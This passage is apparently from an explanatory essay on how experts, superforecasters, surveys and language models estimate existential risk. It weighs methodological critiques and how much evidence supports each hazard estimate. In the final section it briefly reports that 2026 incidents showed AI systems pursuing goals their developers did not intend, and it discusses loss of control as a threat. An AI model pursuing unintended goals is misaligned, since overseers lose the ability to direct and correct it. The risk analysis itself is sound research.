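The other results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts even more so than the superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. People's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of existential risk.

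The results give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure for AI. In the follow-up survey, they put the risk more than four times as high if AI can replace human labour by 2070. A superforecaster who now thinks that likely should give a figure nearer 1% than 0.4%, unless they have also become more confident in the safeguards.

### Who answered, and how they were asked

People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most people. The same is probably true of the summit attendees and the Harvard audience, whose median for AI was about ten times that of the AI researchers. The tournament's experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority.

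Asking only technical specialists doesn't solve the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. People who were already worried may be more likely to study the arguments, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether studying them makes people worry.

The wording of the questions matters too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking researchers to put a number on extinction encourages the idea. Grace and colleagues asked the question in several ways, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%. This answers part of the objection, since the result did not depend on one wording, but every version still raised the possibility of extinction.

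The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the public. People who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, which is the difference between 1 in 50 and 1 in 50 million. The odds version may also have included examples of very unlikely events, so the format might not explain the whole gap. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter. Some of the tournament's participants also seem to have struggled with small numbers. Ten of 161 put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at exactly zero, which no evidence could justify.

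People normally correct such mistakes with practice. Weather forecasters learn what a 10% chance means because they find out every day whether it rained, but nobody gets that feedback on extinction. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecaster who gave a 1% risk will look only about 5% better than one who gave 6%, because the first gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 94%.

Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence if they all learned from the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the AI survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. The models were probably trained on many of the same human estimates, including Ord's 1 in 10, so their agreement adds almost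 no evidence about the size of the risk.

### Are the numbers exaggerated?

David Thorstad argued in a series of essays in 2023 that writers on existential risk have overstated several dangers, and that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are higher than the evidence supports. The pandemic figure is easier to dispute. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who take the danger seriously, called the chance of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low" in 2017. Even a third of Ord's 1 in 30, about 1%, would be roughly a hundred times the superforecasters' estimate. Ord's estimate covers a broader outcome and a period about 20 years longer, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Thorstad seems right that nobody has published an argument strong enough to support a figure as high as 1 in 30.

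Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the method as well as the results. Besides criticizing transhumanism, they argue that a small, unrepresentative group relies too much on subjective probabilities for one hazard at a time. Estimating each hazard separately leaves out how disasters combine and how vulnerable societies are to them. Giving probabilities also makes guesses look precise, and governments might use them to justify extreme measures. These objections are good reasons to consult more kinds of people and to study vulnerability directly. They don't show whether the present figures are too high or too low, though ignoring how disasters combine could easily make them too low.

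Defenders of the estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number still act as if they had one. A government that spends nothing on a danger has in effect decided that the risk is tiny or that nothing can be done. Karger also argues that publishing figures helps people say where they disagree. A risk that is hard to quantify isn't necessarily negligible. Very low forecasts, such as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, need particular caution because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning may be much larger than the probability forecast.

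Even the sceptical figures are high by ordinary standards. A 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. When asked in the tournament how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of eight. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers.

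People can also make some decisions without agreeing on the size of a risk, for example when they agree that it is too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

But "not negligible" covers a very wide range. Hadshar lists estimates of existential risk from AI as low as 0.0005%, and Ord's estimate of 10% is 20,000 times higher. If the low figure is right, a small research programme may be enough, but if Ord's is right, almost nothing else would matter as much.

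### Which estimates have the best evidence?

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, gives three reasons why these probabilities are hard to estimate. Some events are so rare that there is little data, some have no precedent, and some disasters would involve several dangers acting together. These problems affect the hazards very differently.

Scientists have some data on natural hazards, though they are sparse. Besides surveying asteroids, scientists have used geology to estimate roughly how often the largest eruptions happen, and astronomy to estimate that a stellar explosion close enough to destroy much of the ozone layer occurs about once every 250 to 500 million years. The review concludes that the chance of extinction from such causes is extremely low.

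Researchers have physical models and some history to draw on for nuclear war and climate change, but the models describe mass death, not extinction. According to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and Ord said in 2024 that he knew of no scientifically established way for today's arsenals to do it. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore mostly an allowance for what scientists may have missed. Similarly, research on species loss documents how much people depend on ecosystems but doesn't describe a route to human extinction.

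The partial record of weapons programmes, laboratory accidents and past epidemics provides useful evidence about whether somebody might release a dangerous engineered pathogen, but little evidence about whether such a pathogen could kill everyone. The review finds that an engineered pandemic could more plausibly cause extinction in combination with other disasters than on its own, and nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of such combinations.

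Estimates of existential risk are highest for AI, but the evidence for putting a number on that risk is among the weakest. The incidents of 2026 show that AI systems can pursue goals their developers didn't intend, but the remaining steps to extinction or permanent loss of control depend on machines that don't exist. The evidence is weaker still for molecular nanotechnology, which the review mentions only briefly, alongside physics experiments and unknown future inventions.

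Estimates of these risks tend to be highest where there is the least evidence. A sceptic might say this is because people rely on imagination when they lack data. It could also be because the worst dangers do come from new technologies, which have no record to study. We can't tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right.
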